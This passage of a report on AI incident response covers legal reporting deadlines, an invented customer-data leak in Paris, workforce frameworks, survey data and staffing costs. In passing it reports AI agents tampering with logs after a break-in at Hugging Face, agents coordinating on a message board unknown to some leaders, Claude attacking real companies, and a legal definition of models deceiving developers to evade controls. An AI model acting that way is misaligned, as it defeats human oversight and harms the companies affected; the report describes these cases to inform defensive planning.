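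An ordinary deployer can use some of the practices without changing them. An online shop can score incidents by severity, rehearse losing its customer-service agent, and require a manager's approval before switching the agent back on. The shop cannot check where copies of the model's weights are, and it may not be able to get the agent's full reasoning from the supplier. Its contract with the supplier would have to cover these tasks.

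Banks have more specific guidance. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for assessing everyday uses of AI such as credit decisions, fraud detection and customer service. OCC (2026) has sections on suppliers, performance monitoring, cybersecurity and keeping services running during a disruption. A bank has a stronger reason to follow this framework than a shop does to follow the ten practices, because an examiner may ask to see the results.

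*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that the NIST guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance tells developers to coordinate with affected parties, but it is voluntary, so victims cannot enforce it. If a developer stays silent, the victim has to detect the agents and identify their owner without help.

### Reporting duties in AI laws

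Three recent laws make some AI reports compulsory. The table includes the changes that legislators made to them in 2026.

| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
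| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident that the system caused or probably caused | 15 days, but 10 for a death and 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | In practice 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police for the 24-hour report | 1 January 2026 |
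| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's threshold for a frontier model is ten times higher, at 10²⁶. The EU's separate category of high-risk systems is based on use and includes software that ranks job applicants or assesses people's credit, however small the model.

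Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 of the Act doesn't set a reporting deadline in days. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models suggests reporting within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and within 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights.

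Article 73 also requires a provider to investigate the incident, but the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could interfere with later evaluation of the causes. Responders who rebuild an index or retrain a model too early could therefore break the law as well as lose evidence. A deployer that discovers a serious incident in a high-risk system must immediately tell the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authorities.

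California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries caused by losing control of a model or by someone stealing or tampering with its weights. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

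Under this definition, the break-in at Hugging Face may not have required a report. It injured nobody, and lawyers could dispute whether the agents' tampering with logs was the kind of deception the law describes. The law also doesn't cover most near-misses, although federal agencies want companies to record them. The law counts a developer as large only if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, so the maximum fine for a large developer, $1 million per violation, is less than 0.2% of its yearly revenue.

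### General breach laws

For most organisations, older laws matter more. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a company 72 hours from becoming aware of a personal data breach to notify its data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected without undue delay. A leak counts as a breach whatever the cause, whether an intruder, a software fault or an agent.

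The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, covers many operators of essential and digital services. They must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and, normally, a final report within a month of that notice.

Every American state has a data breach law, which usually applies only to certain kinds of data, such as a name with a bank account number and the code needed to use it. California and New York allow 30 days to notify residents. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material.

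The federal Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will require operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. Congress passed it in 2022, but the duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect. In September, Poireault (2026) wrote in *US* that key details were still uncertain. In November, Mascellino reported that the rule was awaiting White House review.

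### A leak on a Friday

In this invented example, a company in Paris runs an AI assistant that helps customers manage their household bills, using a model rented from a supplier. At 11:00 on Friday 5 February 2027, a customer complains of seeing someone else's bank details. At 16:00, an engineer confirms that a fault in the assistant's memory has mixed up conversations. The leaked text includes names, account numbers and passwords for online banking. The leak affects about 3,000 customers, of whom 1,800 live in the EU, 900 in California and 300 in New York.

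The GDPR reporting period probably starts at 16:00. European regulators consider a company aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that one has occurred, and they allow a short investigation to establish this. Leaving the complaint unread until Monday would not have given the company more time, because it has to investigate promptly. It should record both times in case a regulator asks.

| Deadline | Recipient | Facts the team needs |
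|---|---|---|
| Saturday 6 February, 16:00 | The cybersecurity authority, if NIS2 covers the company and the incident is significant | Whether it suspects an attack, and whether other countries could be affected |
| Monday 8 February, 16:00 | The data protection authority, and the cybersecurity authority again if NIS2 applies | Kinds of data, approximate numbers of people and records, likely consequences, measures taken and a contact person |
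| Without undue delay | Customers in the EU, because the risk is high | What happened, what it could lead to and how they can protect themselves |
| Sunday 7 March | Customers in California and New York, and three New York agencies | Which residents are affected, which of their details leaked, and when |
| Monday 8 March | The cybersecurity authority, if NIS2 applies | The severity, the probable cause and the repairs |
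| 15 days after the Californian notices | California's attorney general | A copy of the notice, because more than 500 residents are affected |

If a 72-hour reporting period starts at 16:00 on a Friday, a company that waits for its lawyers to return at 09:00 on Monday has 7 hours left. The on-call list therefore needs to include someone who can approve a notice to the regulator, as well as an engineer.

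On Friday evening the engineer copies the stored conversations and logs, then turns off the assistant's memory. Customers can still ask general questions. The security analyst looks for signs of an intruder because the company must state in its early warning whether it suspects one. It can answer, "We have found no sign of an attack so far," if that is true.

Counting the affected people is harder. The engineer can find answers that contain text from another customer's conversation by using the session and trace numbers that CoSAI recommends recording. An estimate such as "between 2,500 and 3,500 people" is enough by Monday, because the GDPR allows a company to supply information in stages. By early March, the team needs an exact list, with each person's state and leaked details. The company should tell customers about the passwords long before then, even in places where the law allows it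 to wait 30 days, so they can change them.

None of the AI laws imposes a reporting deadline in this case. The company did not train a frontier model, nobody was injured, and an assistant that explains bills is not a high-risk system. If the company used the same faulty memory in a tool that decided who could get credit, and the leak happened in 2028, Article 73 might apply. The provider would then have to consider whether the leak breached laws protecting fundamental rights, including data protection, and if it did, report it within 15 days.

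The timing also changes if the fault is in the supplier's systems. A supplier that processes personal data for the company must notify the company without undue delay, and the company's 72 hours normally begin when the supplier notifies it. The law doesn't set a fixed number of hours for the supplier, so the contract should specify a deadline.

### Whether reports should be compulsory

The main argument for compulsory reports is that companies say too little when reporting is voluntary, as Salesloft did in its first notice about Drift. Regulators can also see patterns that no single victim can. If one agency had received a report from OpenAI about its agents' behaviour on 5 July, and one from Hugging Face a week or so later, it might have connected them before the companies did. But neither California's law nor the EU's clearly required a report about the events of 5 July, so this example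 supports widening the range of events that must be reported as much as it supports making reports compulsory.

Reporting takes time from the people who understand the incident best. In the Paris example, the company has to deal with its customers and up to six public bodies, most of which have their own forms. Early reports can also be wrong. In its slides for NIST's May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum warned against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. The Forum's members are AI developers who would have to meet those deadlines, so they have an interest in longer ones. But Anthropic changed its view of why Claude had attacked real companies between July and September, which supports the warning.

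Staged reporting addresses much of this objection. An organization can first report what has happened, who is affected and whether the danger continues, then explain the cause later. The GDPR works roughly this way, and Article 73 also permits an incomplete first report. A single place to file would reduce the duplication. The European Commission proposed one in November 2025, and also proposed extending the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and raising the threshold for notifying regulators.

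Fear of liability is harder to remove, especially since California's lawsuit against OpenAI. The wording of a reporting deadline can make the problem worse. New York gives developers 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred, so a company worried about liability has a reason to postpone that determination. A deadline that runs from when staff first have good reason to suspect an incident is harder to put off, though it will produce more reports of events that turn out to be harmless.

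CIRCIA offers a reasonable compromise. Courts may not admit a company's report as evidence, and nobody can sue the company merely for submitting it. Victims and regulators can still use the underlying facts if they obtain them some other way. SB 53 gives less protection. It exempts incident reports from California's public records law, but the exemption does not stop the attorney general from using them.

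The Frontier Model Forum also warned against assuming that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond. The Paris company could send every notice on time while its assistant kept showing customers each other's bank details. The company also needs an engineer who can switch off the assistant's memory on a Friday evening and an analyst who can read the logs.

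## The NICE Framework: skills, job definitions and staffing

To hire or train people like those the Paris company needed, a manager first has to describe their work. American employers and colleges share a vocabulary for this, the Workforce Framework for Cybersecurity, usually called the NICE Framework after the NIST programme that maintains it.

### Tasks, knowledge and skills

NIST first published the framework in 2017 and now keeps its contents in a separate catalogue of short statements, according to NIST's *Change Logs*. NIST's *NICE Framework Components* (2025) defines a task as a piece of work, and knowledge and skills as what a person needs to know or be able to do to complete it. A work role, such as incident response, groups related tasks with the knowledge and skills they require. One person in a small company may fill several roles, so a role is not the same as a job. The April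 2026 edition has 962 tasks, 693 knowledge statements and 556 skill statements, according to NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026).

NIST tries to keep the statements specific. In December 2025 it removed "Skill in implementing countermeasures" as too broad, but it has kept "Skill in evaluating supplier trustworthiness", which Drift's customers could have used. A manager can apply the same test to a job advertisement. A candidate learns very little from "Experience with AI incidents". For the call centre whose assistant promised free returns, one task might be to rebuild a search index from approved documents. The person would need to know how the system splits documents into passages and be skilled in comparing failure rates over repeated runs. An interviewer could check that skill by showing the candidate the results of 300 test runs and asking whether the repair worked.

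### The AI security competency area

The framework also has competency areas, which CISA's *NICE Framework Competency Areas* describes as clusters of related knowledge and skill statements. Employers can attach one to a work role or use it alone, for example to find gaps in a team's training. A competency area contains no tasks, so it does not define a job.

NIST gave AI security a title and a description in March 2024 but added no knowledge or skill statements until December 2025. *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025) lists 70 knowledge statements and 20 skill statements for the area. NIST wrote 31 of the knowledge statements and 7 of the skill statements specifically for it. The other 52 were already in the NICE catalogue, so more than half of the list also applies to conventional security work. Most of the statements cover knowledge, which a course can teach, but responders also need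 practice.

NIST changed the description at the same time. The earlier version, which CISA still reproduces, covered securing AI against attack, containing it where people use it, and reducing the threat from AI or users with malicious intent. The new version covers understanding AI systems and using them securely, with the most benefit and the least risk. This description suits an office worker using a chatbot better than an incident responder. But a description is only a summary, so the change does not prove that NIST dropped containment from the statements.

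NIST's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Cybersecurity Workforce* describes a further plan to add AI to existing work roles and perhaps create new ones. It distinguishes the security of AI (protecting AI systems from attack) from security through AI (such as using a model to find odd network traffic). So far NIST has not created a role devoted to AI. The one role it added in April 2026 deals with risks from technology suppliers and would suit somebody responsible for tokens like Drift's. A company that wants an AI incident responder still has to add to the ordinary incident responder role.

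### The Defense Department's AI roles

The US Defense Department's (DoD) *Cyber Workforce Framework* grew out of the original NICE Framework and has 74 work roles, five of which concern AI. CAE Community, a network of colleges that teach cybersecurity, lists these five with the department's code numbers. The table summarises DoD's definitions, and its last column relates each role to the work of maintenance and response teams.

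| Role | Code | Main work | Part in maintenance and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI/ML Specialist | 623 | Designs and builds AI software | Writes secure code and checks that models perform as designed |
| AI Test & Evaluation Specialist | 673 | Tests whether AI is reliable and secure, and stays so | Decides how strict a test should be and reports concerns to leaders |
| AI Risk & Ethics Specialist | 733 | Assesses technical and social risks, from purchase or design to use | Arranges ways for users and developers to report concerns |
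| AI Adoption Specialist | 753 | Supports people who use AI tools | Would probably hear about faults early |
| AI Innovation Leader | 902 | Sets plans and policy for AI | Could settle in advance who may stop a system |

The AI/ML Specialist is the role closest to a maintenance engineer. DoD's *AI/ML Specialist* lists ordinary software tasks, such as finding flaws in code, alongside tasks specific to models. Because testing is a separate role, engineers need not judge systems they built, which they might have to do under CoSAI's chart. DoD's *AI Test & Evaluation Specialist* makes the tester responsible for deciding how much assurance test results provide.

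DoD's *AI Risk & Ethics Specialist* lists working with colleagues on health records and other personal data among the role's duties. Someone in this role could have decided in advance which conversations Anthropic's engineers were allowed to read during an investigation.

None of the five definitions makes incident response the main job, so the department still depends on its conventional responders when an alert comes in. The definitions also do not show how many people fill the roles. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2023 that the department had not taken all the steps needed to define and identify its AI workforce.

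### How an incident responder's tasks change

The next table compares an ordinary incident responder's tasks with the same person's tasks when the affected system is an AI agent.

| Task | Conventional system | AI agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel access | Disable accounts, keys and tokens | The same, including the agent's own | None |
| Keep a chain of custody | Record who has held each piece of evidence | The same | None |
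| Collect evidence | Copy disks, logins and network records | Also copy prompts, answers, tool calls, retrieved files and version numbers | Larger |
| Contain the incident | Isolate a machine or an account | Disable one tool, make the agent read-only, or hand a topic to staff | Different |
| Test the repair | Confirm that the patch works | Run many examples and compare failure rates | Different |
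| Decide whether an attacker gave the agent its instructions | Seldom arises | Compare the agent's actions with everything it read | New |
| Decide whether the model may resume work | Seldom arises | Consider what the model learned in training, as well as the state of the servers | New |

A security analyst who moves into this work mainly needs to learn statistics and get some experience of how models fail. A machine learning engineer mainly needs security skills, since people used to repairing a service quickly may not think to preserve evidence first. OpenAI's restart on 7 July 2026, after repairs to only the server, shows why the work in the last row requires both kinds of knowledge.

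### What maintenance engineers do

The best-known account of maintenance work, *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022), is based on interviews with 18 machine learning engineers who worked on products such as chatbots, self-driving cars and financial software. The engineers described repeating four activities: collecting and labelling data, experimenting to improve the model, evaluating it through several stages of release, and watching for drops in performance. Some took turns on call, and some kept an older model or a few simple rules ready in case the current model failed.

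The researchers concluded that success depended on velocity, validation and versioning. Engineers needed to try ideas quickly, find bad ones early, and keep track of versions so they could return to an earlier one. These aims can conflict, because every extra test before a release slows the next experiment. The study's eighteen interviews can reveal such habits but are too few to measure how common they are.

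The interviews also came before ChatGPT. A company that rents its model no longer labels data or trains anything, and its engineers work on prompts, retrieved documents and tests instead. Microsoft's incident records and OpenAI's Codex investigation suggest that monitoring and versioning remain central, while much of the data work has moved to model suppliers.

### ISACA's survey of 2026

ISACA, an international association for people who audit, manage and secure computer systems, asked security staff about AI incidents in its annual survey, published on 22 September 2026. *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) reports the most widely quoted result: 71% of organisations had run no AI incident exercise, 30% had not begun to address their response to AI incidents, and 3% had mature, formal procedures for it.

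The 71% applies only to Europe. *Adopted, Not Rehearsed* (Hinton, 2026) compares the answers of 494 Europeans with those of the full sample of more than 1,800 people, which includes them. Mascellino does not say which respondents the 3% and the 30% describe, but they are probably European as well, because other figures in the same article match the European column and not the worldwide one. The table also includes staffing and funding figures from *European cyber teams understaffed as AI threats rise* (Lagonsin, 2026) and *AI attacks driving cybersecurity workers to the brink* (Information Age, 2026).

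| Answer | Worldwide | Europe only |
|---|---|---|
| No AI incident exercises | 64% | 71% |
| Regular AI incident exercises | 8% | 5% |
| Team understaffed | 58% | 56% |
| Team underfunded | 55% | 55% |
| Expect an attack within a year | 45% | 54% |
| High confidence in detection and response | 42% | 39% |

Hinton warns that the gap between 5% in Europe and 8% worldwide may be due to chance. It is probably real, because the worldwide figure includes the Europeans, which understates the difference. If everyone answered, about 9% of respondents outside Europe held regular exercises, and random samples of this size would seldom produce a four-point gap by chance. A bigger problem is that the samples were not random, since people chose whether to answer. A security analyst may also not know about a drill that the machine learning department ran.

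The exercises that do take place may not cover the incidents described in earlier sections. Of AI-related exercises, 24% included sensitive data leaking through AI systems, 23% included AI-assisted phishing and fraud, and 21% included staff misusing generative AI. AI-assisted phishing falls outside NIST's definition of an AI cybersecurity incident, and none of the three scenarios involves an agent that exceeds its limits or a model that has become less accurate. Teams can find better scenarios in the material CISA published after its own exercises.

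Other surveys also found weak preparation. In a separate poll of more than 3,400 people by ISACA (2026), 56% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system during a security incident, as SC Media's *AI adoption outpaces governance, creating risks for businesses* (2026) reports. Hinton also cites a survey of 3,200 IT and security managers conducted for Cohesity, which sells data recovery products. In that survey, 39% thought their recovery plans fully covered attacks on AI systems, but only 3% thought the plans suited threats from the most advanced AI.

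### Skills and hiring

The scarcest AI skill in ISACA's survey was LLM SecOps, the day-to-day security of systems built on language models. Forty-five per cent of respondents named it as a gap, up from 33% in 2025 and 24% in 2024. According to Enterprise Security Tech, 95% of the 16,029 professionals surveyed in 2025 by the training body ISC2 reported at least one skills gap.

New graduates may not fill these gaps quickly. Information Age reports that 47% of ISACA's respondents saw a lack of incident response skills in recent graduates, the gap they named most often. Even so, the share of employers that consider earlier security experience important fell from 73% in 2024 to 62%, while 67% now look for adaptability. Adaptable hires can learn the work, but experienced staff need time to teach them.

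Companies can instead retrain existing staff, particularly engineers who already know their models. Yet ISACA (2025) found that only 29% of enterprises trained other staff for security roles, down from 41% a year earlier, even though many security workers had entered the field that way. General AI training has become more common, with 33% of organisations giving it to all employees, up from 22% (ISACA, 2026). This training may help staff notice and report strange answers, but it will not teach them technical repairs such as rebuilding a search index.

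The share of teams with unfilled posts fell from 65% in 2025 to 49% in 2026, but the share that called themselves understaffed rose from 55% to 58%. This may be because employers are creating fewer posts, which would fit the complaints about funding, and better job descriptions would not solve that problem.

### The cost of continuous cover

A week has 168 hours. Suppose a security operations centre (SOC) wants one analyst on duty at all times, each analyst works 40 hours a week, and leave and training take up 15% of that. Each is then available for 34 hours, and the number of people needed is

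168 / (40 × 0.85) = 4.9

or about five. A second seat, for an engineer who understands the model, doubles the number to ten. The estimate has little slack. If leave, sickness and training take up 20% of working time, one seat needs 5.25 people. Half-hour handovers between three shifts a day have the same effect, even if absences stay at 15%. Spreading the staff across three time zones spares them night shifts but does not reduce the hours.

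Few companies have enough AI incidents to keep an engineer busy all night. Instead of staffing a night shift, they can put engineers on call, who go about normal life but have to answer alerts, or pay a retainer to an outside response firm that guarantees help within a set time. The next table compares the three arrangements using invented prices. Each employee costs $150,000 a year. On-call engineers share $500 a week and answer two calls a week, each taking three hours at $100 an hour. The outside firm charges $40,000 a year for the first 100 hours and $400 for each hour after that.

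| Arrangement | Yearly cost | When work starts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model engineer always on duty | $750,000 | Within minutes | Little to do on most nights |
| Rota of six engineers the company already employs | $57,200 | Within half an hour | Broken sleep |
| Outside firm | $40,000, or $120,000 in a year with a 300-hour investigation | Within four hours | Does not know the system |

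The permanent seat costs about $693,000 more than the rota. If the seat saves half an hour in each of ten serious incidents a year, it pays for itself only when a half-hour delay costs more than about $69,000. A delay might cost that much at a bank whose agent moves money, but almost certainly not at a shop whose assistant answers delivery questions.

A response within half an hour would have been soon enough to protect the secrets at OpenAI on 19 July 2026. It would have been too slow to stop the three-minute copying at Cloudflare. Most engineers already at their desks would also have been too slow, so a company needs automatic limits on exports for such cases. For many companies, it makes sense to have an analyst on duty with permission to revoke a token or suspend an agent, and a model engineer on call for harder questions.

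The table doesn't show the strain that being on call puts on staff. With six engineers, each is on call for almost nine weeks a year and answers about 17 calls. If two resign, the other four are on call for 13 weeks each, and they may then leave too. In ISACA's survey, 55% of respondents said their organisations struggled to keep qualified staff, and stress was the most common reason for leaving. Managers can reduce the strain by giving engineers time off after a bad night and fixing the alerts that wake them needlessly.

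### Outside firms and insurers

An outside firm has investigated more break-ins than most companies ever will, and can supply several specialists at once. When Hugging Face was attacked, it hired such specialists, but its own staff had to contain the attack. A firm that arrives without access to the logs, prompts and version records will spend its first hours asking for them. The company should agree on access, confidentiality and authority to act when it signs the retainer, then include the firm in a drill.

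Smaller companies often leave daily security to a managed service provider, which looks after computer systems for many clients. SC Media reports that responsibility for AI risk is passing to these providers, often without clear frameworks. The contract should specify whether the provider monitors the AI system's telemetry or only the network around it. A provider that monitors only the network might not notice that the assistant is wrongly promising customers free returns.

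Insurers also influence these arrangements. According to Hinton, they ask applicants about response plans and tabletop exercises, but their questions were written for conventional incidents. So a company can truthfully say it has tested its plan even if it has never rehearsed an AI incident.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insurers approve panels of specialist AI response firms in advance, and encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. The lead author works for an AI insurance company and would benefit from a larger market, but the second proposal would give companies a financial reason to copy evidence before rebuilding anything. A company with such a policy should check whether the policy covers the response firm it has already chosen.

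Insurance coverage for AI incidents is uncertain. Trout and colleagues say that most of the risk from agents falls under general policies that do not mention AI, and that insurers have begun to exclude that risk. They also report that three suppliers' models account for more than 80% of deployments. If one supplier had a serious fault, hundreds of customers could need the same few response firms on the same day, so a retainer should specify who gets help first.

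### A separate AI team or AI skills in the existing one

Companies disagree about whether AI incidents need a team of their own. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* argues that companies should handle AI through their existing incident response, supplier checks and training rather than separately. Carnegie Mellon's team similarly concluded that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities. The NICE statements also support this view, since most of those for AI security came from the existing catalogue.

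A separate team also adds a boundary that information has to cross. At OpenAI, some leaders did not know about the agents' message board, although other people there did. *Relentless Defense* (2026), a survey of 8,000 security practitioners by Cisco, which sells security products, found that six in ten said removing an organisational obstacle, such as disconnected teams, fragmented data or skill gaps, would have made the biggest improvement in their last incident. The published figure combines these obstacles, so it does not show how often the boundary between teams was to blame.

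Skill gaps are also the main argument for specialists. If nobody in the SOC understands language models, adding AI to everyone's duties may mean nobody learns it properly. OpenAI found its small Codex faults after a squad had worked on nothing else for a week. Carnegie Mellon itself set up a named AI team. A general team may also keep postponing AI drills in favour of familiar ones. Only 17% of ISACA's respondents said their organisations included AI incidents in broader exercises.

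The evidence favours a single response team that includes a few AI specialists, although nobody has directly compared this with having a separate AI team. With a single team, nobody has to decide who owns an alert before knowing whether it is an attack or a fault. Staffing a separate team around the clock would also take five more people for each position. The specialists need protected time for AI work and a place on the rota. A large AI developer has enough incidents to justify a dedicated group, provided that it and the main response team use the same incident records and answer to the same commander.

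### Whether AI tools reduce the number of staff

CyberEdge Group's *Four in Five IT Security Pros* (2026) reports that four in five of 1,200 professionals believed they might lose their jobs to AI. The survey measures expectations, and particular tasks give better evidence that AI saves time. In the investigation at Hugging Face, for example, AI tools shortened the analysis of the logs from days to a day or less. Employers are already counting on such savings. In ISACA's survey, 35% of teams relied more on AI or automation to make up for missing technical skills, up 12 points from 2025.

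AI has also given security staff new work. According to Hinton, 51% now help to develop or introduce AI systems, up from 29% in 2024. Staff also have to check what the tools produce, and a speaker quoted in the trade magazine Intelligent CISO warned that constantly switching between tools can exhaust them. Among teams that use AI, the share that automates threat detection and response rose from 32% to 41% in a year, but more teams called themselves understaffed. This does not show that automation failed, because 35% of respondents had also seen more attacks, and the shortage might have been worse without automation.

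Savings depend on how fast the workload grows. Suppose a tool cuts the time to check an alert from 20 minutes to 8. A team that received 100 alerts a day used to spend about 33 hours on them. With the tool, the team saves time only if it receives fewer than 250 alerts a day, and the number could reach 250 if the company adds agents and monitors all of them.

Even a large reduction in workload may not shrink a small team. A busy SOC with three analysts on every shift might manage with two, and so need about five fewer people. A company with one analyst on duty still needs five people to cover that position around the clock, however few alerts they handle, unless it lets software contain incidents at night without waiting for a person.
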